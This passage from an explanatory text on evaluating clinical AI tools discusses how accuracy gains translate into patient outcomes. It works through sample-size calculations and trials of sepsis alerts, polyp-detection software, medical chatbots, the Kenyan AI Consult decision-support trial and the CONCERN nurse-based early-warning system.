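| Recognised only with the tool | Sensitivity of 85% instead of 70% | 15 |
| Treated as a result | Clinicians act on 60% | 9 |
| Spared a bad outcome | Risk falls from 30% to 20% | 0.9 |

Of the nine extra patients who receive treatment, about six would have done well without it and about two have the bad outcome despite it. The tool therefore prevents the bad outcome in roughly one patient in 1,000, and the number of bad outcomes among the 100 sick patients falls from 25.8 to 24.9. A trial would need about 480,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small.

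The success rates of the steps multiply, so improving the model is not always the best way to help more patients. If clinicians treated all 15 of the extra patients, the tool would prevent 1.5 bad outcomes. To get the same gain by improving only the model, developers would have to raise its sensitivity from 85% to 95%.

False positives can cancel the benefit. Suppose the tool also lowers specificity from 90% to 85%. Clinicians then wrongly suspect the condition in 45 more of the 900 patients who don't have it, and treat 27 of them. If the treatment seriously harms 1 in 50 of these people, it causes 0.54 bad events, more than half of the 0.9 that the tool prevents. The harm equals the benefit at 1 in 30, and above that rate patients as a group are worse off with the tool, even though clinicians find more sick patients. A confirmatory test before treatment would spare most of the 27, but it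 costs money and may carry risks of its own.

Trials suggest that such losses are common. *Crossing the chasm from model performance to clinical impact* (Marwaha and Kvedar, 2022) discusses a review of 65 randomised trials of AI prediction tools. In nearly 40% of the trials, patients did no better with the tool than with standard care, although the median AUROC in validation was 0.83. Some of these trials may have been too small to detect a benefit, but some of the successful trials measured only how well a task was done, such as finding more growths in the bowel. Marwaha and Kvedar argue that each prediction needs a matching action, and that developers often choose the action somewhat arbitrarily or leave it to the clinician.

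*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) applications for use in cancer pathways* (Macheka, Ng and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of both problems. In Canada, clinicians who tested software that plans radiotherapy for prostate cancer chose its plans 92% of the time in a simulation, but only 71% in routine care. In the United States, a team used a model to identify patients likely to need acute care during radiotherapy, and decided beforehand that these patients would see a clinician twice a week. With the extra reviews, 12.3% needed acute care, compared with 22.3% without them. Marwaha and Kvedar recommend this approach, but the study took place at a single centre, and Macheka and colleagues rated its risk of bias as serious.

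### Chatbots and the people who use them

When the user is a member of the public, information can be lost before the model produces any output. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) describes a randomised trial of chatbots as medical advisers, led by Oxford researchers and published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, with 1,298 participants in Britain. Doctors helped write ten scenarios, from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain. Participants had to name the likely condition and decide what to do next, such as visiting a doctor or calling an ambulance. Some consulted one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine or the National Health Service (NHS) website.

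When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named the condition in 94.9% of cases, but participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5%. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that people who used search tools did better, at more than 40%. The models alone chose the right next step 56.3% of the time on average, while participants with a chatbot did so less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

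The 94.9% figure is misleading because it comes from complete, well-written cases, which patients don't supply. It also measures whether the model can name the condition, while a patient's safety depends mostly on what they do next. If every participant had received and followed the advice the models gave when tested alone, the share choosing the correct next step would have risen by only about 12 percentage points.

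The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) lists three causes of failure. Users often didn't know what information to provide, small changes in wording produced very different answers, and users struggled to separate good advice from bad when a reply contained both. Two participants given the same scenario, a bleed on the brain, described a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o correctly advised urgent care. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested it was a migraine and recommended rest in a dark room. Some participants also ignored a correct diagnosis.

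A doctor would have asked how the headache began. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's own account and a usable case description the "preformulation gap". It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis in 66. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) attributes the chatbots' failure to training that teaches a model to continue the text it receives and to be helpful, but not to identify what is missing. On this account, the models had the knowledge to ask the right question, but no training objective led them to ask it.

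If so, better training could close much of the gap. StatsChat (2026), a statistics blog, argues that software could in principle learn to take an adequate medical history. The three models date from 2024, and later ones may ask better questions. The participants were also acting out a script. Someone with a real headache might describe it more fully, or less clearly out of fear.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested a newer product, a consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Researchers collected 960 responses to 60 written cases. In 52% of the emergencies, the tool recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. No members of the public took part, so the test measured the model's recommendations alone and cannot show whether people now communicate with chatbots more successfully. The Oxford trial also does not apply to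 clinicians, who know which details matter. Clinicians were the users in a trial of a language-model adviser in Kenyan primary care.

### The Epic sepsis model

The Oxford participants were looking for advice, but nurses and doctors receive sepsis alerts without asking for them, while busy with other patients. The alerts therefore have to be right often enough for staff to keep responding.

In 2018 Epic Systems, a US company that makes electronic health record software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals installed it. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that outside researchers then tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations and found an AUROC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33% (it missed two in three cases) and a positive predictive value of 12% (about seven in eight alerts were false). In other external tests the AUROC ranged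 from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

One likely reason for the poor results is that the model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so an alert that depends on the order arrives too late to change the decision. The alert can still count as a correct prediction in an accuracy study.

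Epic released a second version in 2022. It was built with a different method, and each hospital can adjust it using its own past data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested this version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. They set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

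| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Alerts for each case in the next 12 hours | Median lead over clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 13% | 35 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 26% | 26 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 25% | 22 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 20% | 21 | 3.2 hours |

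The new version was clearly better than the old one, which had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same sites. Among the patients it correctly flagged, it identified many before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a lactate test, so staff had time to act. But the health system with the highest AUROC did not have the highest positive predictive value, because sepsis was rarer there. Staff at every site would have to respond to more than 20 alerts to catch one case that developed in the next 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces the number of alerts but does not make the remaining ones more accurate.

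The study's definition of sepsis makes it hard to judge how useful these alerts are. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians eventually took a culture and gave antibiotics. Patients whose sepsis nobody recognised do not appear as cases, yet they might gain the most from an alert. An alert could also prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which would make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues think such prompting had little effect, since the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when the hospitals switched versions.

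The study was not designed to measure deaths, so eight years after the model's first release it is still unclear whether it saves lives. Even so, Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version, and that more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

Results for a different alert, TREWS, are more encouraging. In a study of 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*, add that the median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter. These results suggest that an alert may help when clinicians act on it quickly, but response times were not randomised. Prompt responses may have been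 more common on well-staffed wards or for patients whose sepsis was easy to recognise, and these patients might have had better outcomes even without the alert.

### Polyp detection in colonoscopy

Some software marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The doctor sees the mark, looks again and usually removes the growth, but it is uncertain whether removing the extra growths found this way prevents cancer.

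*Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, by Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues, summarises 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients. Most of the trials measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. An adenoma is a polyp that can turn into cancer. Advanced adenomas, which are large or look more abnormal under a microscope, are the most likely to do so. The relative risk in the table is the detection rate with the software divided by the rate without it, pooled over the trials. Pooling weights the trials differently from the simple averages, so the relative risk does not exactly match the ratio of those averages.

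| Patients with at least one | Without software | With software | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adenoma | 36.7% | 44.7% | 1.21 (1.15 to 1.28) |
| Advanced adenoma or advanced serrated lesion | 11.5% | 12.7% | 1.16 (1.02 to 1.32) |
| Polyp with little or no potential to become cancer | 28.8% | 34.0% | 1.11 (1.04 to 1.19) |

For every 100 patients, doctors using AI colonoscopy software found an adenoma in eight more people than doctors without it, an advanced lesion in about one more, and a harmless polyp in about five more. Because standard care is to remove nearly all polyps, doctors unnecessarily remove most of those harmless ones. Even without AI, doctors must remove more than 2,000 tiny polyps to prevent one cancer, according to *Diagnostic performance of real-time characterization in artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*.

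Defenders of the software reply that advanced adenomas are too uncommon for single trials to detect a difference, as *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer Screening* argues. The arithmetic supports them, since a trial would need about 11,600 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 11.5% to 12.7% in the share of patients found to have an advanced adenoma. The pooled trials suggest a small gain in advanced lesions. When the reviewers counted advanced adenomas per examination instead of patients who had them, the average rose from 0.12 to 0.13, but the confidence interval was consistent with no difference.

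The gain also varies between settings. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* reports a randomised trial at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, where experienced doctors found adenomas in 38.4% of patients with the software and 37.7% without it. The trial analysed only 497 patients, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

In *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, Downes, Dadswell and colleagues (2026) examined 52 studies of eight products and found no data on later cancers or deaths. Any claim that these products prevent either therefore depends on whether the adenoma detection rate is a good surrogate for those outcomes.

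### Why a surrogate can stop working

A surrogate is valid only if changing it also changes the outcome by a predictable amount. A correlation between the two is not enough. The best evidence comes from several trials that measured both, in which larger effects on the surrogate went along with larger effects on the outcome. For example, extra heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so doctors used drugs to suppress them. Around 1990, the CAST trial found that the drugs suppressed the extra beats but increased deaths.

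The evidence linking the adenoma detection rate to patient outcomes is mostly of the weaker, correlational kind. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Detection and Differentiation of Colon Polyps* reports that doctors' rates range from 7% to 53%, and that patients of doctors with higher rates have fewer later cancers and fewer deaths from bowel cancer. But a doctor with a high rate may also clean the bowel wall more thoroughly, look behind more folds and remove growths more completely. Software raises the rate by marking growths already in the camera's view, but it does not make a hurried doctor look behind a fold. Shahnaz Sultan, who co-wrote the US guideline on these tools, said in a press release that "AI is detecting easy-to-detect lesions" (Patient Care Online, 2025).

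In the pooled trials, doctors working without software found about 31 patients with an advanced lesion for every 100 with an adenoma. Software added only about 15 patients with an advanced lesion for every 100 it added with an adenoma, based on the simple averages, or 24 based on the pooled relative risks. So an extra percentage point of adenoma detection from software probably prevents fewer cancers than one from a more careful doctor.

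Many of the extra adenomas are overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the patient. Downes and colleagues point out that small adenomas are still worth finding because some grow into advanced ones, but most do not become cancer within a patient's lifetime, and a doctor cannot tell which will. Each patient with an overdiagnosed adenoma has it removed and may return for more examinations, yet the detection rate counts that patient as a success.

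Researchers have tried to estimate the net effect with a computer simulation of screening over ten years. Bretthauer and colleagues give these results for every 10,000 people:

| Over ten years, per 10,000 people | Without software | With software | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancers | 82 | 71 | 11 fewer (35 fewer to 17 more) |
| Deaths from bowel cancer | 15 | 13 | 2 fewer (10 fewer to 18 more) |
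| People who need follow-up colonoscopy | 2,645 | 3,280 | 635 more (582 to 688 more) |

On the central estimates, about 58 more people enter follow-up for each cancer prevented. The extra follow-up is close to certain, but the intervals for the effects on cancers and deaths include no benefit. Even the central estimates may be too favourable, because the simulation uses a link between detection and cancer from an observational study of doctors. It assumes that the same link holds when software raises the detection rate, which is disputed.

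Three guideline panels used largely the same evidence and reached three different conclusions. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy voted 13 to 6 for a weak recommendation in favour of the software (Bretthauer and colleagues). A panel working with The BMJ recommended against it (The Hospitalist, 2025). The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation because the certainty of the evidence was very low (HealthDay, 2025).

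The disagreement is mainly about values. The European majority thought most well-informed patients would accept more examinations for a small, uncertain chance of avoiding cancer. The opposing option on its ballot gave more weight to the extra examinations, anxiety and overdiagnosis, which many patients are likely to experience.

In *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026), England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS, allows doctors to use detection software while the NHS gathers more evidence. It allows software that judges the type of polyp only in research studies. NICE's *New AI tools could help save lives*, which describes the November 2025 draft, gave four years for collecting the evidence. That may be enough to learn about follow-up examinations and costs, but it is short for measuring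 an effect on cancers, since the simulation had to run for ten years to produce a difference of 11 in 10,000.

### When accuracy is enough

Requiring an outcome trial for every tool would be unreasonable. The hypothetical tool at the start of this section would need a trial of nearly a million people. Doctors also accept many new laboratory tests and scans based on evidence of accuracy, often with good reason.

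*When Is Measuring Sensitivity and Specificity Sufficient To Evaluate a Diagnostic Test, and When Do We Need Randomized Trials?* (Lord, Irwig and Simes, 2006) explains when an accuracy study is sufficient. It is sufficient if earlier trials have shown that treating the disease helps, and the new test finds the same cases as the old one but is safer or gives fewer false positives. Patients with the disease will then receive the same proven treatment and benefit as before, and other patients will avoid some harm.

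A more sensitive test is harder to judge because it finds extra cases. The treatment trials enrolled only patients the old test identified, and the extra patients may have milder or slower-progressing disease. Lord, Irwig and Simes accept accuracy evidence here if the new test detects the same range and type of disease as the old one, or if treatment works about equally well across the range. Otherwise, researchers need a treatment trial in the kind of patient only the new test finds.

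Evaluators can partly check the first condition by measuring sensitivity separately for mild and severe disease. Elie and Coste use the term "spectrum effect" for differences in a test's accuracy between types of patient or disease. *Target practice* (Lord, Staub and colleagues, 2011) addresses the related problem of choosing target conditions that matter in clinical practice. In colonoscopy, this approach would favour measuring how well doctors find advanced adenomas over counting adenomas of every size.

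The argument works best if clinicians respond to the new test as they did to the old one. That is a reasonable assumption for a blood test that appears in the same place on the same report. It is less safe for AI software that interrupts people or gives advice in conversation, as the Canadian radiotherapy planners and the Oxford participants showed. For these tools, evaluators also have to measure whether users act on the output.

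Some AI tools still meet the conditions. In one randomised trial that Macheka and colleagues describe, software planned the placement of radioactive implants for prostate cancer. The radiation dose was non-inferior to that from manual planning, and planning took less time. If the same patients receive the same treatment at the same dose, there is little reason to expect different outcomes. Software that grades retinal photographs for diabetic damage is also a good candidate if it finds the same disease as human graders with similar sensitivity. Effective treatment exists, and the main remaining question is whether patients with a positive result attend their appointments.

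Stroke software meets the conditions only in part. Gao and colleagues report that the product Viz.ai detects blocked large arteries with a sensitivity of about 78% and a specificity of 97%. Specialists can confirm the blockage on the same scan, and removing the clot is a proven treatment for the kind of patient the software correctly flags. But the software would miss about 22 of every 100 blockages, so it is suitable as an addition to the usual reading rather than a replacement. Its main promised benefit is faster treatment, which an accuracy study does not measure, so a hospital would also need to know how many minutes sooner treatment begins.

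A smartwatch that accurately detects atrial fibrillation may not help the patient. The main trials of blood thinners enrolled patients whose arrhythmia doctors had found in ordinary care. A watch can pick up short episodes in people without symptoms, who may have a lower risk of stroke but would still face the drugs' risk of bleeding. Breast screening raises a similar doubt, because software could find more slow-growing cancers that would never have caused illness. Counting the cancers found at screening cannot resolve this doubt, so MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in mammography, also counted the cancers that appeared between screening rounds.

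## Superiority trials: showing that patients do better

The null hypothesis in a superiority trial is that the outcome is equally common in the groups with and without the tool. The alternative hypothesis is that it is more common in one of them. Investigators can claim superiority if the 95% confidence interval lies entirely on the side of "no difference" that favours the tool.

By chance, a trial may show an effect where none exists or miss a real one. Investigators usually accept a 5% risk of the first error. They also usually aim for a power of at least 80%, where power is the probability that a trial detects a real effect of a stated size.

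### How many patients a trial needs

If each patient either has the outcome or does not, the textbook formula for the number of patients in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the proportion of patients who have the outcome under usual care, and p₂ is the proportion who have it when the tool is used. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false positive, and 0.84 to 80% power. The difference between the proportions is squared, so a trial designed to detect half the effect needs roughly four times as many patients.

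Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested AI Consult, a language-model decision support tool in the electronic records of a Kenyan clinic network. They expected treatment to fail in 2% of patients under usual care and planned the trial to detect a reduction to 1%. The formula gives about 2,300 patients in each group, or 4,600 in all.

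That number is too low for a trial with cluster randomisation, and the investigators assigned clinicians instead of patients. To correct it, statisticians multiply the sample size by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

The average number of patients per cluster is m. The intracluster correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clusters. It is 0 if patients of one clinician are no more alike than any other patients, and 1 if all of a clinician's patients have the same outcome. Even a very small ICC matters when clusters are large. Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, which implies an ICC of only 0.006.

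They also expected to lose 10% of patients before the end of follow-up, so the total has to be divided by 0.9. The right-hand column below repeats the calculation for a smaller effect.

| Patients needed in total | Failures fall from 2.0% to 1.0% | Failures fall from 2.0% to 1.6% |
|---|---|---|
| By the formula alone | 4,600 | 34,700 |
| With a design effect of 1.5 | 6,900 | 52,000 |
| With 10% lost to follow-up | 7,700 | 58,000 |

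The investigators aimed to enrol 9,000 patients, somewhat more than the formula requires, with 100 clinicians treating about 90 patients each. A trial of this size could detect a halving of treatment failures, but had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a fall of a fifth, from 2.0% to 1.6%. That smaller reduction would still be worthwhile from software that costs little to run.

Keeping the trial open for longer would not have solved the problem either, because the design effect grows with m, the number of patients each clinician sees. With 100 clinicians and the same ICC, even an unlimited number of patients would provide no more information than about 18,000 independent patients, and detecting the smaller effect requires 34,700. The investigators would have needed about 640 clinicians with 90 patients each, which is several times the number of clinicians the clinic network employed.

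### The Kenyan trial of AI Consult

Penda Health runs 16 private primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who complete a three-year diploma and treat everything from coughs to high blood pressure. Whenever an officer finishes a section of the patient's record, software called AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model, checks the entry and shows a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The officer can ignore the advice.

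Agweyu and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025. Research assistants telephoned the patients after 3 and 14 days, and a panel of family physicians decided which reported events were treatment failures. The patients, research assistants and panel did not know which officers had the tool.

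Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI Consult group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because treatment failure was rare, the odds ratio is almost the same as a ratio of risks. The adjusted estimate suggests about a quarter fewer failures with the tool, but the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

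The raw percentages point the other way. Without adjustment the odds ratio is about 1.08, slightly worse with the tool. The two results can differ because the groups attended different clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI Consult group but only 9% of the control group. Another, Pipeline, supplied 2% and 13%. An invented example with two clinics shows what such an imbalance can do:

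| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, where failures are common | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B, where failures are less common | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) | 60 of 3,000 (2.0%) |
| Both clinics | 105 of 4,000 (2.6%) | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic but appears to do slight harm in the combined figures, because most patients in the tool's group attended the clinic where failures were more common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The Kenyan investigators' model accounts for the clinic and the officer, so it relies largely on comparisons between patients in the same clinic.

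The 103 officers were spread over 16 clinics, with only six or seven per clinic, so chance could easily put most of a clinic's officers in one group. The investigators could have reduced the imbalance by randomising separately within each clinic, but their published methods describe blocks of four, six or eight officers instead.

The adjusted result is the better guide, since clinics differ in the patients they see. But it is less certain than it looks, because there were only 196 treatment failures, about 12 per clinic, and the estimate depends on how the model handles such small numbers. When the investigators also adjusted for characteristics such as patients' age and diagnosis, the odds ratio was 0.72 (0.50 to 1.03). In a further analysis of the effect in each clinic, 14 of the 16 estimates favoured the tool, though this method pulls each estimate towards the average, so their agreement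 is weaker evidence than 14 separate results would be.

Missing outcomes add some uncertainty. The investigators lost contact with 61 patients in the AI Consult group and 29 in the control group, and these 90 missing outcomes are a lot compared with 196 failures. The main analysis also left out 254 patients who saw more than one officer.

### What the null result rules out

The trial did not show that AI Consult reduces treatment failure. The confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.55 to 1.08, is compatible with anything from a large reduction in failures to a slight increase. Nor does the result establish that the tool makes no difference, which would require an equivalence margin fixed in advance.

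The interval just excludes the halving of failures that the investigators had planned for (an odds ratio of about 0.50). The absolute effect is less conclusive. The estimate was 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more, which includes the planned effect of 10 fewer. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that a large benefit is unlikely and that a modest one remains possible, which is a fair reading of both results.

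They attribute the imprecision partly to a lower event rate than anticipated, but the rate in the control group was 2.0%, which matches the 2% they had planned for. Their optimistic assumption was that the intervention would halve the number of patients who fail to recover, which few changes to primary care do. A trial planned around such a large effect is likely to end without a clear answer if the true effect is smaller.

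The article's abstract describes the tool as safe, but the investigators warn that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms. Reassuringly, reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events (27 hospitalisations and 6 deaths) to the tool. In the main analysis, 14 patients in the AI Consult group and 17 in the control group went to hospital or died. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but the interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the data are compatible with anything from a large reduction in the odds of these events to almost a doubling.

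### Better decisions without measurably better outcomes

The same trial found clear improvements in what officers wrote down. The panel reviewed the records of 2,000 consultations. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 favours the tool in the first two rows, and an odds ratio above 1 favours it in the others.

| Outcome | Kind of measure | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
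| Treatment failure within 14 days | Composite | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Hospitalisation or death within 14 days | Patient-centred | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Appropriate diagnosis recorded | Process | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Comprehensive clinical note | Process | 1.68 (1.24 to 2.27) |
| Appropriate treatment plan recorded | Process | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
| Correct antibiotic use in patients with fever | Process | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
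| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | Process | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
| High patient satisfaction | Patient-reported | 1.02 (0.70 to 1.49) |

Officers could copy parts of the software's advice into the record, and the panel judged the diagnosis and plan from that record, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than in the care. The measures of what officers prescribed and diagnosed did not improve, although some covered few patients (315 for the measure of antibiotics for fever).

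Officers also did not follow much of the advice. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts, the most serious kind, and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officer's response justified in only 28.4%. Most of the potential benefit in these cases was lost when the officer decided what to do.

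An earlier study at the same clinics had raised expectations. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without a nearly identical version of AI Consult. The team came from Penda Health, the Nairobi County government and OpenAI. Independent physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Every clinician with the tool who answered a survey said it had improved the quality of their care.

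In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two studies therefore agree more than their headlines suggest, since both found better records but could not demonstrate better outcomes.

According to Korom and colleagues, the tool prevented one diagnostic error in every 18 visits. Together with the 16% reduction, this implies that physicians found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits without the tool. In the later trial, treatment failed in only 2% of patients. The definitions differ, but most errors evidently do not lead to treatment failure within two weeks. The main reason is that many people in primary care have conditions that get better with little or no treatment, as Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's investigators, says in NIHR Birmingham Biomedical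 Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). For example, a wrong diagnosis of a viral infection may never affect the patient.

Two features of the setting may have reduced the difference between the groups. Penda already audited its clinicians, and earlier automated reminders and other quality work had raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%. Less well-organised clinics might have more to gain. Some officers in the control group had probably used AI Consult before the trial, since the earlier study took place in the same network only months earlier. In that study, the share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35% as clinicians learned to avoid the problems that triggered these alerts. If control officers kept those habits, they gave better care than officers who had never seen the tool.

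The delivery of the tool also differed. Korom and colleagues report that its effect grew after Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use it. In the trial, nobody introduced new incentives to follow the advice. This makes the trial a better test of simply switching the software on, but a weaker test of what it could achieve with more support.

### Choosing the primary outcome

A trial's sample size and main conclusion depend on its primary outcome. That outcome is fairly easy to choose for a tool with one task. For a tool that reads stroke scans, it could be disability after three months. AI Consult advises on infections, injuries, rashes and chronic disease in infants and adults, so no single disease outcome would capture its value.

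Deaths and hospital admissions matter whatever the diagnosis, but they are rare in primary care. Two academics hired by the sponsor to study extending the Kenyan trial estimated that it would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest effects on these events. In the control group, 0.37% of patients went to hospital or died. The formula gives a sample size of about 120,000 patients to detect a one-quarter reduction in that rate, before any allowance for clustering. The investigators and their partners decided not to extend the trial.

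The trial's outcome was treatment failure, a composite that counts a patient as having the outcome if any one of several events occurs. These events included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription, a life-threatening event and death. Combining events makes the outcome more common, so a trial needs fewer patients.

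Composite results can be hard to interpret, because a patient who comes back with a cough counts as much as a patient who dies. Of the 196 patients with a treatment failure, at most 31 had gone to hospital or died, so the result mainly reflects milder events. The Kenyan composite also mixes patient-centred outcomes with process measures such as inappropriate prescriptions, which are failures of care even if the patient recovers. If a tool reduces one component but increases another, the effects can cancel out in the total. Readers need the results for each component to know what changed.

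Investigators can also follow only the patients whose care the tool could change. Suppose software flags an important concern in one visit in ten, and treatment fails in 8% of the flagged patients and 2% of patients overall. If the software cuts failures among flagged patients from 8% to 6% and does nothing for the rest, the overall rate falls from 2.0% to 1.8%. A trial that followed everyone would need about 146,000 patients, compared with about 5,100 if it followed only flagged patients. Investigators could find those 5,100 among about 51,000 visits. For a fair comparison, the software has to run silently in the control group so that investigators can identify the patients it would have flagged.

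A trial of 15,965 hospital patients in Taiwan tested software that read ECGs and warned the doctor when it predicted a high risk of death. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that 3.6% of patients in the intervention group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The reduction was mainly among patients whose ECGs the software had classified as high risk. Among them, the death rate was 31% lower in the intervention group (hazard ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.90). The investigators had planned this subgroup analysis in advance, which makes it more credible than one chosen after the results were known.

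### CONCERN: a trial that found fewer deaths

Hospital nurses often notice that a patient is getting worse before the measurements show it. They then check on the patient more often, take a blood pressure in the middle of the night or hold back a scheduled drug. CONCERN, an early-warning system that Columbia University researchers developed with partners in Boston, looks for these patterns in nurses' records. Every hour it gives each patient a green, yellow or red risk level, which doctors and nurses see as an icon in their patient list, without being interrupted.

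In tests on past data, CONCERN was about as accurate as a widely used score based on vital signs, according to the trial's protocol (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021), in *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*). Its advantage was that it detected deterioration up to 42 hours earlier. Comparing AUROCs alone would have given a hospital little reason to choose it.

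The researchers randomised whole hospital units so that staff on a unit would see scores for either all of their patients or none. The trial covered 74 units in two US health systems and lasted a year, and *Nature Medicine* published the results in April 2025. Patient Safety Solutions' *New Early Warning System Integrates Nurse Surveillance Patterns* (2025) reports 33,024 hospital stays with CONCERN and 27,869 with usual care. NEJM Journal Watch reports in-hospital mortality of 0.55% with the system and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. The adjusted results below combine the figures from Patient Safety Solutions with confidence intervals from a summary by the physician Peter Liu.

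| Outcome | Adjusted ratio, CONCERN against usual care (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) |
| Length of stay | 0.91 (0.90 to 0.93) |
| Sepsis | 0.93 (0.86 to 0.99) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.43) |

Some of the published figures do not quite agree. Liu gives the ratio for sepsis as 0.96, but the reported 7.5% reduction corresponds to 0.93. Both summaries report that stays were 11.2% shorter, but a ratio of 0.91 implies 9%. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that stays were more than half a day shorter.

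The one unfavourable result was an increase in transfers to intensive care, which the protocol had listed among the outcomes that CONCERN was supposed to reduce. The extra transfers may explain the fall in deaths, if staff moved patients to intensive care while treatment could still help. Kelly Gleason, a nurse researcher at Johns Hopkins, considers the trial strong, but in UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study* she raises the possibility that some of the extra patients may have recovered without a transfer. Liu advises hospitals to expand their intensive care capacity before they adopt the system. If the researchers had combined deaths and unplanned transfers into a composite outcome, the rise in transfers could have hidden the fall in deaths.

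CONCERN prevented 4 deaths per 1,000 patients, an absolute effect no larger than the 5 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 that Agweyu and colleagues estimated in Kenya after adjustment. CONCERN could detect its effect mainly because it had more than six times as many patients. By the formula, detecting a fall in mortality from 0.95% to 0.55% requires about 14,600 patients before any allowance for clustering, and CONCERN had 60,893. A trial the size of the Kenyan one, with the same design effect, would have had less than a 50% chance of detecting that fall.

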